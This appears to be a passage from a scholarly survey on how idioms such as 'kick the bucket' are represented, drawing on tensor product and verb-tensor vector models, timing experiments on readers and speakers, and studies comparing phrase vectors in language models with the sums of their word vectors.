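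The argument from "pail" still applies to a reader, which cannot separate the two nouns if their vectors are identical. If the vectors differ only slightly, the reader has to magnify the difference. If "pail" had been (1, 3.01), the unit would have to multiply the gap between the two nouns by 100, and an error of 0.01 in the encoding would be enough to make it interpret kicking a pail as dying. So a network that relies on a reader benefits from keeping some record of the exact word as well as its meaning.

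### Repairs inside the encoding

Someone who wants the encoding itself to carry the idiom's meaning can change it in at least four ways. The definition of each change determines its effect on the contrast. The resource estimates below assume vectors of 300 numbers.

The first way to encode an idiom is to use *one filler for the whole phrase*. In a tree, "die" fills the role of the verb phrase, so "he kicked the bucket" becomes he ⊗ left + die ⊗ right. "He died" has the same vector, as it should in a theory of meaning. Storing one vector for each of the 34,000 frozen expressions of various kinds in the French survey that Abeillé and Schabes used would take about 10 million numbers, which is small by the standards of current models.

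Like Westerståhl's atom, this filler has no parts, so unbinding the object role returns nothing for an adjective to describe. The two readings also have different shapes, since only the literal one has words two levels down. Al-Mehairi and colleagues criticise TPRs for this kind of mismatch, saying that it is unclear how to compare "joke" with "funny joke". For an idiom, this means that nothing in the vector for the figurative reading connects it with buckets.

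The second repair keeps the words and *adds a term for the phrase*:

kick ⊗ r_V + bucket ⊗ r_O + die ⊗ r_P

where r_P is a new role for the meaning of the whole. The word terms cancel in the contrast as before, so the contrast is exactly die ⊗ r_P, or W(die ⊗ r_P) in the transformed version. That gives researchers something to look for. If a model stores idioms this way, taking the difference of differences over four suitable phrases should isolate the stored vector, provided that none of the other three phrases is an idiom too.

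This encoding puts the second claim in vector form by storing the phrase while keeping its parts in place. It requires one vector per idiom and one extra role. The extra role needs its own dimension, because three two-dimensional role vectors cannot be linearly independent, and without independence unbinding is not exact. The individual words can still take adjectives and plurals. But the encoding now contains both a death and a kick, so a reader has to know that no kick takes place when the phrase role has a filler.

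Extra terms of this kind can encode any pattern of meanings. Zadrozny's language, for example, has 10 verbs and 100 nouns. An additive encoding gives each word a vector, and those 110 vectors determine the encodings of all 1,000 phrases. Each exception needs one extra term, so 1,000 extra terms would cover a language in which every phrase was an idiom. The algebra of TPRs therefore doesn't support the third claim unless its defender limits how many extra terms a speaker or a network can have. The algebra does provide a way to state such a limit, as the number of extra terms per regular phrase.

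The third repair makes *roles depend on neighbouring words*. Instead of "object", the role of "bucket" might be "comes after kick", and the role of "kick" might be "comes before bucket". Smolensky discusses this scheme because earlier networks used it to learn English past tenses. Whether a verb takes the ending heard in "buzzed", "bussed" or "weeded" depends on the sound before the ending, wherever in the word that sound falls, so roles defined by neighbours suit the task. They also let a network encode two pairs at once without confusing them. If a network adds the encodings of "ab" and "cd" using roles for first and second position, it gets the same result as for "ad" and "cb", but with neighbour roles the results differ.

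For two verbs and two nouns, the contrast becomes

(kick − boot) ⊗ (before-bucket − before-pail) + (bucket − pail) ⊗ (after-kick − after-boot)

which is generally not zero. How large it is depends on where the role vectors come from. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) builds the role "between x and y" by multiplying the vectors of x and y. The role for a new pair of neighbours then needs no learning, but each part of the contrast is a product of two differences between near-synonyms, and a product of small numbers is very small. If every role has an unrelated vector of its own, the contrast can be large, but what the network learned about "before-bucket" tells it nothing about "before-pail".

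Multiplying a word by both of its neighbours also makes the encoding much larger. If each word is a vector of 300 numbers, the product has 300 × 300 × 300, or 27 million, numbers. Binding words to ten positions, each represented by a vector of ten numbers, takes only 3,000. When McCoy and colleagues tested small networks that manipulate lists of letters, 729 neighbour roles gave a poorer fit than 21 roles based on position. Smolensky notes that neighbour roles cannot distinguish a string of three identical symbols from a string of four. Idioms pose a simpler problem, because their key words may not be adjacent. The word after "kick" is "the", and in "kick the proverbial bucket" the word before "bucket" is "proverbial".

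For a noun to contribute differently after different verbs, its role must depend on which verb it follows. Smolensky describes a network by James McClelland and Alan Kawamoto in which each verb has its own roles, such as the one who loves or the thing that breaks. With one role for "thing kicked" and another for "thing booted", "bucket" can contribute differently after the two verbs. Some of the roles that McCoy and colleagues use combine two positions, for example "verb, as seen from the object noun". These roles are the same for "kick" and "boot", so "bucket" contributes the same thing after either verb.

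### Blends of symbols

The remaining repair drops the assumption that a role has one filler. In Gradient Symbolic Computation, a later development of Smolensky's work, a position can hold a blend of symbols, each active to its own degree, according to his abstract for the University of Maryland's *Baggett Lectures*. Smolensky and Goldrick's *Gradient Symbolic Representations in Grammar* applies this idea to French liaison, the consonant that speakers pronounce between some pairs of words and drop elsewhere. Phonologists have long argued over whether the consonant belongs to the first word or the second, and Smolensky and Goldrick propose that it belongs partly to each.

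The dispute about idioms is similar, with one side stressing the whole phrase and the other its parts, so the idea extends easily. The object role in "bit his tongue" might hold the literal tongue with an activation of 0.2, while the meaning "hold back from speaking" dominates elsewhere. An adjective like "thirst-swollen" could then modify the literal tongue, and stronger activation could explain why some idioms take such adjectives more easily than others.

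But a blend alone doesn't change the contrast. If "kick" is always 0.9 kicking and 0.1 dying, it contributes the same mixture before "pail" as before "bucket", and the four phrases still cancel. The weights have to depend on the other word. *Discrete symbolic optimization and Boltzmann sampling by continuous neural dynamics* (2018) explains how the framework ranks structures by a score called Harmony, which can include heavy penalties for particular symbols in particular roles. An idiom would need a term that rewards "die" in the verb role only when "bucket" is the object. Storing that term might take a single number, besides the vector for the sense. As with the other repairs, knowing one idiom's number doesn't help with the next idiom.

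Blends also have a weakness that comes straight from the zero contrast. Imagine a listener halfway between the two readings of "pull strings", with half of "pull cords" and half of "exploit connections". Adding these up gives

½(pull + exploit) ⊗ r_V + ½(cords + connections) ⊗ r_O

Half of "pull connections" plus half of "exploit cords" gives the same vector as half of "pull cords" plus half of "exploit connections". The encoding records that two verb senses and two noun senses are active, but not which verb sense belongs with which noun sense. This is Smolensky's confusion of "ab" and "cd" with "ad" and "cb". The grammar can resolve it by giving the two sensible pairs a higher Harmony than the two odd ones, but then the knowledge of the idiom is in the grammar rather than the blend. A representation that multiplied the verb by the noun would keep the pairs apart, but it would need 300 ×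 300 numbers for every pair.

| Repair | Interaction contrast | Extra storage | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filler for the phrase | the stored filler minus the literal encoding | 300 numbers per idiom | the phrase as a unit, but no changes inside it |
| Added phrase term | the stored term | 300 numbers per idiom and one more role | changes to the words of a known idiom |
| Neighbour-dependent roles | products of two differences | up to 27 million numbers per encoding | effects of similar neighbours, if roles share structure |
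| Blends with context-dependent weights | depends on the weights | at least one weight per idiom, and a vector per sense | intermediate degrees of literalness |

### Verbs that act on their objects

Another family of models represents different kinds of words in different ways. Bob Coecke, Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh and Stephen Clark proposed that a noun is a vector and a transitive verb is a tensor, a three-dimensional block of numbers that combines a subject and an object into a vector for the sentence. Al-Mehairi and colleagues illustrate this with "clowns tell jokes". The model multiplies each number in the block for "tell" by one number from "clowns" and one from "jokes", then adds up the results. Sentences of any length end up in the same space, so "he kicked the bucket" can be compared directly with "he died".

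They also describe how this family differs from TPRs. A TPR places the filler vectors side by side and applies a linear map to them. The verb-tensor model first multiplies the vectors together and then applies a map that is linear in each of them separately, so the words can interact from the start.

With the subject held fixed, a verb is a matrix K that turns an object vector into a sentence vector. The contrast over the four phrases is then

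K_kick bucket − K_kick pail − K_boot bucket + K_boot pail = (K_kick − K_boot)(bucket − pail)

This follows from multiplying out the right-hand side. The length of the result cannot exceed the length of (bucket − pail) times the most that the matrix (K_kick − K_boot) can stretch any vector. So the verb-tensor model allows an idiom, but the differences between the two verbs and between the two nouns limit the size of the idiom's effect.

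Let the first number in a sentence vector measure kicking a container and the second measure dying. Suppose "bucket" is (1, 0.1) and "pail" is (1, −0.1), so that they are only 0.2 apart. The following matrices give the right answer for all four phrases:

```
K_boot:   1    0        K_kick:   0.5   -5
          0    0                  0.5    5
```

"Boot the bucket", "boot the pail" and "kick the pail" all come out as (1, 0), which is kicking without dying. "Kick the bucket" comes out as (0, 1), which is dying without kicking. The contrast is (−1, 1), with a length of about 1.41. Since the nouns are 0.2 apart, the two verb matrices must differ by a stretch of at least 7.07 to produce this contrast, and they differ by 7.11. If they differed by only 0.5, as one might expect of two verbs for the same action, the contrast could be at most 0.1.

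The large numbers in K_kick also produce wrong meanings for phrases with other nouns. If "tub" lies midway between the two nouns, at (1, 0), "kick the tub" comes out as (0.5, 0.5), which is half kicking and half dying. A "basin" at (1, 0.3) gives (−1, 2), which is a negative value for kicking and twice the idiom's value for dying. English speakers don't interpret these phrases this way. They treat the idiom as a sharp exception at one noun, while a linear map's output has to change steadily from each noun to the next.

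More dimensions reduce the problem but don't solve it. To add the idiom to an otherwise literal verb, the model needs a vector u that switches the correction on for "bucket" and off for "pail", so that u · bucket = 1 and u · pail = 0. Subtracting the second condition from the first gives u · (bucket − pail) = 1. If the two nouns are 0.2 apart, u must have a length of at least 5. For an unrelated noun of length 1 that points in a random direction among 300 dimensions, the correction is typically about 5/√300, or 0.29. Phrases like "kick the ball" would typically shift by almost a third of the step from kicking to dying, towards death for some nouns and away from it for others. A careful choice of u can leave particular nouns unaffected, but a vector of 300 numbers can meet at most 300 independent conditions, and English has many more nouns than that.

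Near-synonyms are therefore the hardest case for this family. The closer "pail" is to "bucket", the longer u has to be and the more the idiom affects the meanings of other phrases. If the two nouns have the same vector, the contrast is zero whatever the verbs are. The bound on the verbs concerns the direction in which their matrices differ most, so "kick" and "boot" can still agree closely on balls, doors and shins as long as they disagree strongly in the direction from "pail" to "bucket".

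Verb tensors are also large. If the vectors for subjects, objects and sentences have 300 dimensions each, a transitive verb takes 27 million numbers and a thousand such verbs take 27 billion, even if the model stores no idioms as such. A verb can apply to any noun that has a vector. This helps with new literal phrases but is a problem for idioms, because the model also extends an idiom's exceptional meaning to nouns outside the idiom.

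The sentence vector doesn't preserve the words either. Once "kick the bucket" has become (0, 1), the word "bucket" can't be recovered from it, so an adjective added later has nothing to modify. Al-Mehairi and colleagues propose combining the two families of models, though for reasons unrelated to idioms. One simple combination could keep the TPR of the words and add the verb tensor's output in a separate role. This output would act like the added phrase term, except that the model would compute the phrase's meaning instead of looking it up. The words would stay available, but the model would still give "kick the tub" a meaning that is half "die".

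## Evidence from experiments on readers and speakers

The algebra doesn't determine whether a mind stores an idiom as one filler, as words with an extra term for the phrase, or as words that a later stage interprets. Psychologists have tried to narrow the possibilities by timing people while they read, hear or say idioms. Many of their experiments use *priming*, in which one word or phrase makes a person process another faster. This effect suggests that the two are connected in memory.

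### Why people recognise idioms quickly

Swinney and Cutler (1979), in *The access and processing of idiomatic expressions*, timed people as they decided whether strings of words were acceptable English phrases. People accepted idioms such as "break the ice" faster than matched phrases such as "break the cup". This advantage held regardless of the category of idiom, how likely the words in a phrase were to follow one another, and how aware people were that the list contained idioms.

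This result supports the *long word* model, in which people store "break the ice" as a single entry in the mental lexicon, much like "icebreaker". Looking up one entry takes less time than combining three, so people recognise the idiom sooner.

It is well established that people recognize idioms faster than comparable phrases, but this may have little to do with their being idioms. In *Why are idioms recognized fast?*, Tabossi (2009) had people judge whether strings were meaningful. People were faster on decomposable idioms, non-decomposable idioms and clichés than on matched controls, and by comparable amounts. If clichés get the same advantage, it probably comes from knowing the phrase. The speed is therefore evidence that people remember familiar wording, which they could do without storing a special meaning for it.

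### When the figurative meaning becomes active

Cristina Cacciari and Patrizia Tabossi (1988) tested when listeners reach an idiom's figurative meaning. Participants heard Italian sentences containing idioms and then decided whether letters on a screen formed a word. People decide faster when the word is related to a meaning they already have in mind, so the experimenters compared response times for words related to the literal and figurative meanings. *Lexical access during the production of idiomatic phrases* (Sprenger, Levelt and Kempen, 2006) reports that when the context gave no hint of an idiom, the literal meaning of the last word became active about 300 milliseconds before the idiom's figurative meaning. When the context did suggest the idiom, both meanings were available at once.

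The long word model doesn't predict this delay, since a listener who has heard all of a word normally has its meaning. Cacciari and Tabossi instead proposed the *configuration hypothesis*. On this account, the listener processes the words in the ordinary way until she recognises them as a familiar configuration, which gives her the figurative meaning. The idiom needs no special versions of its words. Tabossi and Cacciari (1988), in *Context Effects in the Comprehension of Idioms*, add that every idiom built around a verb has a "key", a component especially important for detecting it. The listener can't recognise the idiom until she reaches the key.

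The hypothesis implies that listeners should recognise some idioms before the phrase ends. Tabossi, Fanari and Wolf (2005), in *Spoken Idiom Recognition*, found this for predictable idioms, whose figurative meaning was already active halfway through. People were also slower to recognise the next word when it gave the start of a predictable idiom a sensible literal ending. An English equivalent would be hearing "she let the cat out of the" and being slow to recognise "basket". But the figurative meanings of unpredictable idioms were also available by the end of the phrase, even in neutral contexts. This is hard to reconcile with a general delay of 300 ms, so the delay probably depends on the idioms and the method.

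Sprenger and colleagues also object that the configuration hypothesis doesn't explain why an idiom allows some grammatical changes and not others, and that its definition of a key can't be used to find the key of an arbitrary idiom. They suggest replacing the key with a threshold. Each word would add some activation to the idiom, and the listener would recognise the idiom once the total was high enough. This is much like the thresholded unit that can detect "kick" and "bucket" together in an additive encoding.

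Readers also keep track of grammar inside an idiom. Konopka and Bock (2009), in *Lexical or syntactic control of sentence formulation?*, describe a 2001 experiment by Peterson, Burgess, Dell and Eberhard. Participants read an unfinished sentence, such as one about a frail old man that stopped at "he would soon kick the", and then read aloud a noun such as "town" or a verb such as "grow". Neither word completes the idiom, but only the noun fits the grammar. The verb slowed people down as much after idiomatic fragments as after literal ones, regardless of how frozen the idiom was. This is another problem for the long word model, because a reader waiting for the rest of a long word would have no reason to prefer a noun.

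In several brain imaging studies, idioms activated the brain's language areas more widely than literal sentences did, which is surprising if understanding an idiom is as easy as looking up a word. The extra activity could come from processing the separate words, from choosing between two meanings, or from both, so it does little to distinguish the models that keep the words active.

### Whether decomposable idioms are easier

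The configuration hypothesis treats "pop the question" and "kick the bucket" alike. Raymond Gibbs and Nandini Nayak's *idiom decomposition hypothesis* holds that people analyse a decomposable idiom part by part, much as they would a literal phrase, so such idioms should be easier to understand. In 1989, Gibbs, Nayak and Cutting reported that people processed decomposable idioms faster than non-decomposable ones.

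*Processing idiomatic expressions* (Tabossi, 2008) tested the hypothesis in three experiments, and all three produced evidence against it. People had clear intuitions about decomposability for very few idioms. The results did not support the claim that decomposability affects an idiom's grammatical flexibility. People recognised idioms faster than literal counterparts whether or not the idioms were decomposable.

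These failures don't quite refute the hypothesis. In some other experiments, people responded sooner to words related to an idiom's figurative meaning if the idiom was decomposable. Libben and Titone (2008), in *The multidetermined nature of idiom processing*, concluded that decomposability plays a limited role in the earliest stages of comprehension. So decomposability may have an effect that is small, late, or limited to certain tasks.

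A larger problem is how experimenters decide which idioms are decomposable. Gibbs and Nayak had people sort idioms by whether the individual words contributed to the figurative meaning. Geeraert, Baayen and Newman, in *"Spilling the bag" on idiomatic variation*, report that this measure proved unreliable and that participants in later replications performed at chance.

Unreliable sorting affects positive and negative results differently. Suppose decomposable idioms really are faster by an amount D, and an experimenter puts a proportion e of each kind into the wrong group. The expected difference between the groups is then

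(1 − 2e) × D

If a quarter of the idioms are in the wrong group, half of the effect disappears. If the sorting is no better than chance, e is one half and the whole effect disappears. A failure to find an effect is therefore weak evidence that there is none. A positive result is also uncertain, because the people who sorted the idioms may have been influenced by something else, such as familiarity, and the two groups would then differ in that too.

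Rating idioms on a scale avoids forcing them into categories, but averaging the ratings can hide disagreement. Sprenger and colleagues had 40 people rate the decomposability of their Dutch idioms from 1 to 6. The idioms' average ratings ran from 2.7 to 5.0, so none came close to the bottom of the scale. Perhaps none of the idioms was as indivisible as "kick the bucket", but the raters may also have disagreed. An idiom that half of them score 1 and half score 6 averages 3.5, the same as a partly decomposable idiom that half score 3 and half score 4.

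Such disagreement would not be surprising, because a rater can invent a paraphrase that divides an idiom as easily as a linguist can. Even "kick the bucket" may deserve more than the lowest score, because "kick" implies a quick or sudden death, as Hamblin and Gibbs (1999) point out in *Why You Can't Kick the Bucket as You Slowly Die*. A rater who notices this could reasonably say that the verb contributes something to the meaning, though "bucket" still doesn't. The grammatical tests with adjectives and pronouns have problems, but they seem more informative than a general rating for deciding whether a particular word has its own meaning.

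### Blends of two idioms

A speaker starts with a meaning, such as "die", and has to find the words for it, which is the reverse of what a listener does. Cutting and Bock (1997), in *That's the way the cookie bounces*, studied this by provoking slips of the tongue. They briefly showed people two idioms, such as "meet your maker" and "kick the bucket", and two seconds later cued them to say one. People sometimes mixed up the idioms, as in the paper's title, which combines "that's the way the cookie crumbles" with "that's the way the ball bounces".

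Speakers blended idioms with the same grammatical structure more often than idioms with different structures. In these errors, they tended to replace a word with one of the same class, such as a noun with a noun or a verb with a verb. In the second experiment, they were more likely to blend an idiom with a literal phrase if the phrase's meaning resembled the idiom's literal meaning. Speakers therefore seem to activate an idiom's literal meaning even when they intend the figurative one.

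The third experiment compared non-decomposable pairs, such as "shoot the breeze" and "chew the fat", with decomposable pairs, such as "hold your tongue" and "button your lip". If speakers store decomposable idioms more loosely, they should make more errors with them. The error rates were the same for both types. This result also depends on how the idioms were classified, but it does not support the view that only decomposable idioms have active parts.

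Cutting and Bock proposed a *hybrid model*, in which an idiom is a unit at one level and separate words at another. The idiom has its own concept, and that concept activates the ordinary entries for its words together with a phrasal frame, a grammatical pattern with empty slots. Two idioms can blend because they share a frame. Decomposability matters only at the level of concepts, where "pop the question" is linked to both "suddenly" and "propose".

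Sprenger and colleagues noticed that nothing in this model determines which noun goes into which slot of an idiom. "A wolf in sheep's clothing" activates "wolf", "sheep" and a frame with slots for nouns, so the speaker might just as well say "a sheep in wolf's clothing". This is the same problem as storing "cats chase dogs" as a set of words, because the model has the fillers and the roles but doesn't pair them.

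### Priming an idiom through one of its words

Slips of the tongue may not be a good guide to fluent speech, so Sprenger and colleagues ran three experiments that mainly measured how quickly Dutch speakers gave the correct response.

In the first experiment, 16 students learned to say a particular phrase in response to each prompt. Each idiom was paired with a literal phrase containing the same noun. After the name "Laura", some participants said "viel buiten de boot" (literally "fell outside the boat"), meaning she was excluded from the group. Others said "ging met de boot" ("took the boat"). As the prompt appeared, they heard either the noun from their phrase or an unrelated word. The table shows the average time before they began to speak.

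| Phrase | After an unrelated word | After the phrase's own noun | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 890 ms | 833 ms | 57 ms |
| Idiomatic | 922 ms | 807 ms | 115 ms |

The noun came at the end of the phrase, but response time was measured only until the speaker began the first word. Sprenger and colleagues infer that hearing "boot" activates the stored idiom, which then activates its other words. In a literal phrase, "boot" has no such connection to "ging", so hearing it helps the speaker retrieve only the noun.

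The difference between the two gains was 58 ms, which was statistically significant. But 32 ms of it comes from idioms being slower than literal phrases after an unrelated word, and only 26 ms from idioms being faster after the noun. Neither of these differences was clearly reliable by itself. The participants had rehearsed the literal phrases until they were fluent and then said each one about 16 times, so those phrases may have become partly stored too. That would make a difference between idioms and literal phrases harder to find, which counts in favour of the result.

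By itself, the first experiment doesn't rule out the long word model, because hearing "boot" might help with any long word that contains that sound. To address this, the second experiment showed participants the beginning of an idiom, such as "Jan viel door de" ("Jan fell through the"), and had them say its last word, here "mand" ("basket"). The idiom means that Jan was exposed or failed. Participants also heard a word related to "mand" in meaning, such as "korf" (another word for a basket), related in sound, such as "map" ("file"), or unrelated.

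When words came 150 ms before the fragment, those related in meaning made people 76 ms faster than unrelated ones. This gain shrank to 22 ms when the words came 200 ms after the fragment. Words related in sound gave their largest gain, 109 ms, when they came at the same time as the fragment. The gain from "korf" is the most informative because the idiom's meaning, being exposed, has nothing to do with baskets. "Korf" could therefore help only if the "mand" in the idiom is connected to the ordinary word.

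This is also evidence against a mental lexicon that gives each idiomatic word a completely separate entry, as some grammars do with "beans-i". Sailer and Bargmann's grammar fits the result better, because its idiomatic words keep a record of their ordinary meanings.

The third experiment tested the connection in the other direction. Participants prepared to complete an idiom, but on half of the trials a word appeared and they had to read it aloud instead. If preparing to say "mand" activates the idea of a basket, "korf" should be easier to read. Participants read such related words 11 ms faster when they appeared 200 ms after the fragment. The effect was about as large at 100 ms but less consistent across idioms, and it disappeared at 300 and 400 ms. Speakers seem to activate the literal meanings of an idiom's words, but only weakly and briefly.

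When Sprenger and colleagues added the decomposability ratings to their analysis, the gain in the first experiment didn't depend on the ratings. In the other two experiments, the ratings had some effects, but these were inconsistent. No idiom had an average rating near the bottom of the scale, so the results are weak evidence about the least decomposable idioms.

### A stored phrase that assigns positions

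To repair the hybrid model, Sprenger and colleagues replaced the phrasal frame with a *superlemma*. In theories of speaking, a lemma is the entry that contains a word's grammatical properties but not its sounds. A superlemma is a similar entry for a whole phrase. It links to the ordinary lemmas of the phrase's words and specifies how they are related. For "hit the road", for example, it specifies that "hit" is the verb and "road" is its object. The stored phrase then determines the positions of "wolf" and "sheep".

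A superlemma competes with other entries in the way that single words do. A speaker who wants to say that someone left might choose "leave" or "hit the road", and the model gives the probability of the idiom as

P(hit the road) = activation of "hit the road" / total activation of all lemmas and superlemmas

Once the speaker has selected the superlemma, it activates the words and limits how she can use them. In the example, it rules out the passive of "hit" and an adjective before "road".

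Of all the psychological models, this one is closest to the second claim. It stores the phrase as a unit, keeps the ordinary words and pairs each of them with a role. It also resembles the vector encoding that adds a term for the phrase to the terms for the words. But its grammatical limits look too strict, given how many altered idioms Bargmann found on the web. At least some of those limits would need to be preferences that a speaker can override.

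### Whether idioms have a grammar of their own

If an idiom's grammar comes from its own entry, using the idiom should influence the grammar of unrelated sentences less than using a literal phrase does. Konopka and Bock tested this with phrasal verbs, which consist of a verb and a particle. English speakers can put the particle before or after the object, both in idioms ("the teenager shot off his mouth" or "shot his mouth off") and in literal phrasal verbs ("sent in his application" or "sent his application in").

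People tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just produced. In the main experiment, 96 students read sentences one word at a time, at a tenth of a second per word. After each sentence they did a short task with digits and then repeated the sentence from memory. Because they had to reconstruct it, they sometimes moved the particle, and the previous sentence influenced where they put it.

The proportion of sentences that people recalled with the particle at the end was 5.9 percentage points higher after an idiomatic sentence with that order than after an idiomatic sentence with the particle next to the verb. For literal sentences, the difference was 5.3 points. The two effects were statistically indistinguishable, so people apparently transfer structure from idioms as readily as from literal phrases. Konopka and Bock concluded that speakers use general procedures for building sentences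 even when the phrase is an idiom.

The evidence is less clear for idioms with a fixed order, such as "brought up the rear", for which a separately stored grammar is most plausible. An earlier experiment in the same paper included these, with 128 participants but only 16 priming sentences, because English has few suitable phrases. Priming was 5 points after idioms and 8 after literal phrases, and it was 10 points after phrases with a flexible order and 3 after those with a fixed order. Neither difference was reliable, but the effect of fixed idioms was small enough for Konopka and Bock to wonder whether such idioms have a peculiar status.

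Konopka and Bock also found signs that people store phrasal verbs as units. Repeating the whole phrasal verb in the next sentence raised the priming effect to 18 points, from 6 when nothing was repeated. Repeating only the verb or only the particle did not increase it. The result is suggestive, but it rests on 144 responses to four pairs of sentences and only just reached significance.

In each of these pairs, one sentence used the phrasal verb idiomatically and the other used it literally, as in "the bartender picked up a girl" and "the janitor picked up the garbage". The two uses of "picked up" have different meanings, so the unit that produced the increase must include the wording but need not include a figurative meaning.

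The results count against a superlemma that supplies all of an idiom's grammar, but they don't refute superlemmas in general. As Konopka and Bock acknowledge, each entry could contain its own copy of the same grammatical information. In adults, that would be hard to distinguish from a single set of rules for all phrases. A weaker superlemma could also specify only which word goes where and leave general procedures to build the sentence.

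### Why response times leave the format open

The experiments support a moderate version of the second claim. People remember familiar idioms as phrases, but when they use them, the individual words keep their grammatical properties and, at least briefly, their literal meanings. The evidence about individual words is stronger than the evidence that people remember idioms as phrases, because it comes from several tasks and from both readers and speakers. People must also store the figurative meaning somewhere, but it is uncertain whether they store it in a single entry for the phrase.

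The extra 58 ms in the first Dutch experiment is the most direct evidence for such an entry, but other arrangements could produce it. A speaker could store "hit the road" in two ways. In the first, a unit for the phrase has links to "hit", "the" and "road". In the second, there is no such unit, but "hit" and "road" are linked because she has used them together so often. In both cases, activation reaches "hit" when she hears "road", so she should start speaking sooner. The second arrangement still has to get from the combination of words to the meaning "leave", but a later stage with a threshold could do that.

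The 58 ms is a difference of differences, like the interaction contrast, but it is calculated from response times, which cover every stage between the prompt and the first sound. An interaction could arise at any of those stages. A speaker might have a strictly additive record of the words and still show the effect because of how she selects them for speech.

Priming from "korf" to "mand" has the same limitation. It suggests that the ordinary word is active, but this could happen whether a person's encoding pairs "mand" with the object role or has a single filler for the idiom, with a link to "mand" outside the encoding. Each trial gives only a response time, which indicates how easily a word became available but not what structure made it available.

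## Evidence from word vectors and the behaviour of language models

Researchers can read a language model's vectors directly and compare the vector for a phrase with the vectors for its words, whereas a psychologist has to infer what a speaker has stored from how quickly the speaker responds. Researchers can also give the model sentences that contain idioms and check its translations or answers.

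### Comparing a phrase with the sum of its words

The oldest version of this comparison uses static word vectors, where each word has one vector regardless of context. A program learns these vectors from a large body of text, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. Before training, researchers join the words of a compound such as "grey matter", meaning the brain, into one token ("grey_matter") throughout the text. The program then learns an *observed* vector for the compound as if it were a single word. Researchers compare this with a *composed* vector, which is the sum of the vectors for "grey" and "matter".

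Suppose each vector has three numbers, for how often an expression occurs near talk of colours, of substances and of thinking:

```
              colours   substances   thinking
grey             3          1           0
matter           0          3           0
composed         3          4           0
observed         0          3           4
```

Cosine similarity, the usual measure, multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors, adds up the results and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The composed and observed vectors both have length 5, so their cosine is 12/25, or 0.48. If "grey matter" appeared in roughly the same contexts as its words, its observed vector might be (2, 5, 1), and the cosine would be 0.95. The actual observed vector minus the composed one is (−3,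 −1, 4), the extra term that an additive encoding would need for this compound.

Researchers repeat this for many compounds and correlate the cosines with people's ratings of how much of each compound's meaning comes from its words. In 2011, Siva Reddy and colleagues published ratings for 90 English compounds. Silvio Cordeiro and colleagues later added ratings for more English compounds and for Portuguese and French ones. Miletić and Schulte im Walde, in *Semantics of Multiword Expressions in Transformer-Based Models*, give some of the later ratings, on a scale from 0 to 5: 1.9 for "fairy tale", 4.4 for "insurance policy" and 4.7 for "birth rate". They also report that Cordeiro's group reached a correlation of 0.73 with the English ratings and 0.60 with the Portuguese ones.

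These results support the first claim, since the compounds that people judge idiomatic are largely the ones for which adding the word vectors gives the wrong result. They are no evidence for the second claim, because the experimenters created the stored unit themselves by joining the words.

Transformers don't normally have a single token for a compound, so researchers have to build its vector from those of its tokens. An early attempt with BERT, a transformer that reads the text on both sides of each word, reached correlations of only 0.37 for English and 0.26 for Portuguese. Miletić and Schulte im Walde later got up to 0.71 from BERT by using its early layers and comparing compounds with their contexts. A low correlation may therefore mean only that the researchers chose the wrong layers or the wrong comparison.

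### Predicting a phrase from its two halves

Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, tested how far a model's phrase vectors are additive. They took 823,000 phrases from a corpus with annotated grammar and split each in two, for example "green eggs and ham" into "green eggs" and "and ham". They tried to predict the vector for the whole phrase from the vectors for its halves. The vectors came from the final layer of BERT, two similar models (RoBERTa and DeBERTa) and GPT-2.

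Some of their formulas simply added the two vectors or copied one of them, and the most complex was a small neural network. In most cases the best was

r(x) = α₁ r(a) + α₂ r(b) + β

where r(a) and r(b) are the vectors for the halves, and the weights α₁ and α₂ and the vector β are the same for every phrase. For BERT the weights were 12 and 20, so the second half counted for more. This formula is an additive encoding with a constant, and its interaction contrast is always zero. Anything that belongs to a phrase as a whole must therefore show up in the prediction error.

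The vectors in BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa all point in roughly the same direction, which makes every cosine high and the errors look tiny. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but adding 10 as a third number to both raises it to 0.99. Even plain addition produced vectors with an average cosine of 0.92 to the real ones in BERT, and above 0.99 in the other two models. Liu and Neubig therefore also measured how far each prediction was from the vector of a random phrase, and their formula still did best in most cases.

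They then checked whether the errors were larger for idioms. They matched each idiom with ordinary phrases that had the same grammar and a similar frequency, such as "distribute among poor parishioners" for "sail under false colors". Three people rated 1,001 phrases for compositionality. The correlations between these ratings and the accuracy of the predictions ranged from −0.05 to 0.19, depending on the model and the kind of vector. Using the best vectors to pick the idiom from a matched pair gave the right answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

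The errors were partly systematic. In all but one set of vectors, they were larger for names such as those of people and companies, which also have a meaning as a whole. They also depended on phrase length. When Liu and Neubig averaged all the token vectors, longer phrases were much easier to predict, probably because an average over many tokens changes little when a few of them change. The study shows that an additive formula approximates phrase vectors fairly well in these small, older models, but the remaining error mixes several effects and so is a poor measure of idiomaticity.

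### Swapping in synonyms

Another way to test a phrase vector is to replace the phrase and see how much the vector changes. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (He, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) did this for 280 English and 180 Portuguese noun compounds in 32,200 sentences, using four kinds of replacement.

| Replacement | Example | When the meaning should survive |
|---|---|---|
| A synonym of the whole compound | "brain" for "grey matter" | always |
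| One of its words | "matter" for "grey matter" | only if the compound is compositional |
| A synonym of each word | "silvery material" for "grey matter" | only if the compound is compositional |
| Two random words of similar frequency | "supermarket city" for "police car" | never |

In comparisons of whole sentences, cosine similarity mostly measured word overlap. Nearly every replacement gave a high cosine, even the random ones. The English sentences from real texts had 23.4 words on average, so the two versions shared more than 91 per cent of their words. The cosine also rose with sentence length, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.88 for random replacements.

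They therefore compared the vectors for the compounds alone, averaging each one over its tokens. Synonyms of the whole compound were on average no closer to it than synonyms of its separate words, and a single word from the compound was closer than either. For "grey matter" and "brain", the cosine similarity ranged from 0.27 in Word2Vec, a static model, to 0.81 in LLaMA2, a language model with 13 billion parameters.

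Since a cosine of 0.8 means different things in different models, they also rescaled the results. If s is the similarity to a replacement and r the similarity to a random one, the scaled similarity is

(s − r) / (1 − r)

A cosine of 0.95 is rescaled to 0.5 if random replacements already score 0.90. On this scale, LLaMA2 did about as well as Word2Vec. Informative sentences gave no real advantage over bare ones like "This is an eager beaver". The more idiomatic a compound was, the further its representation tended to be from that of its true synonym. He and colleagues conclude that these models do not yet represent idiomatic meaning accurately.

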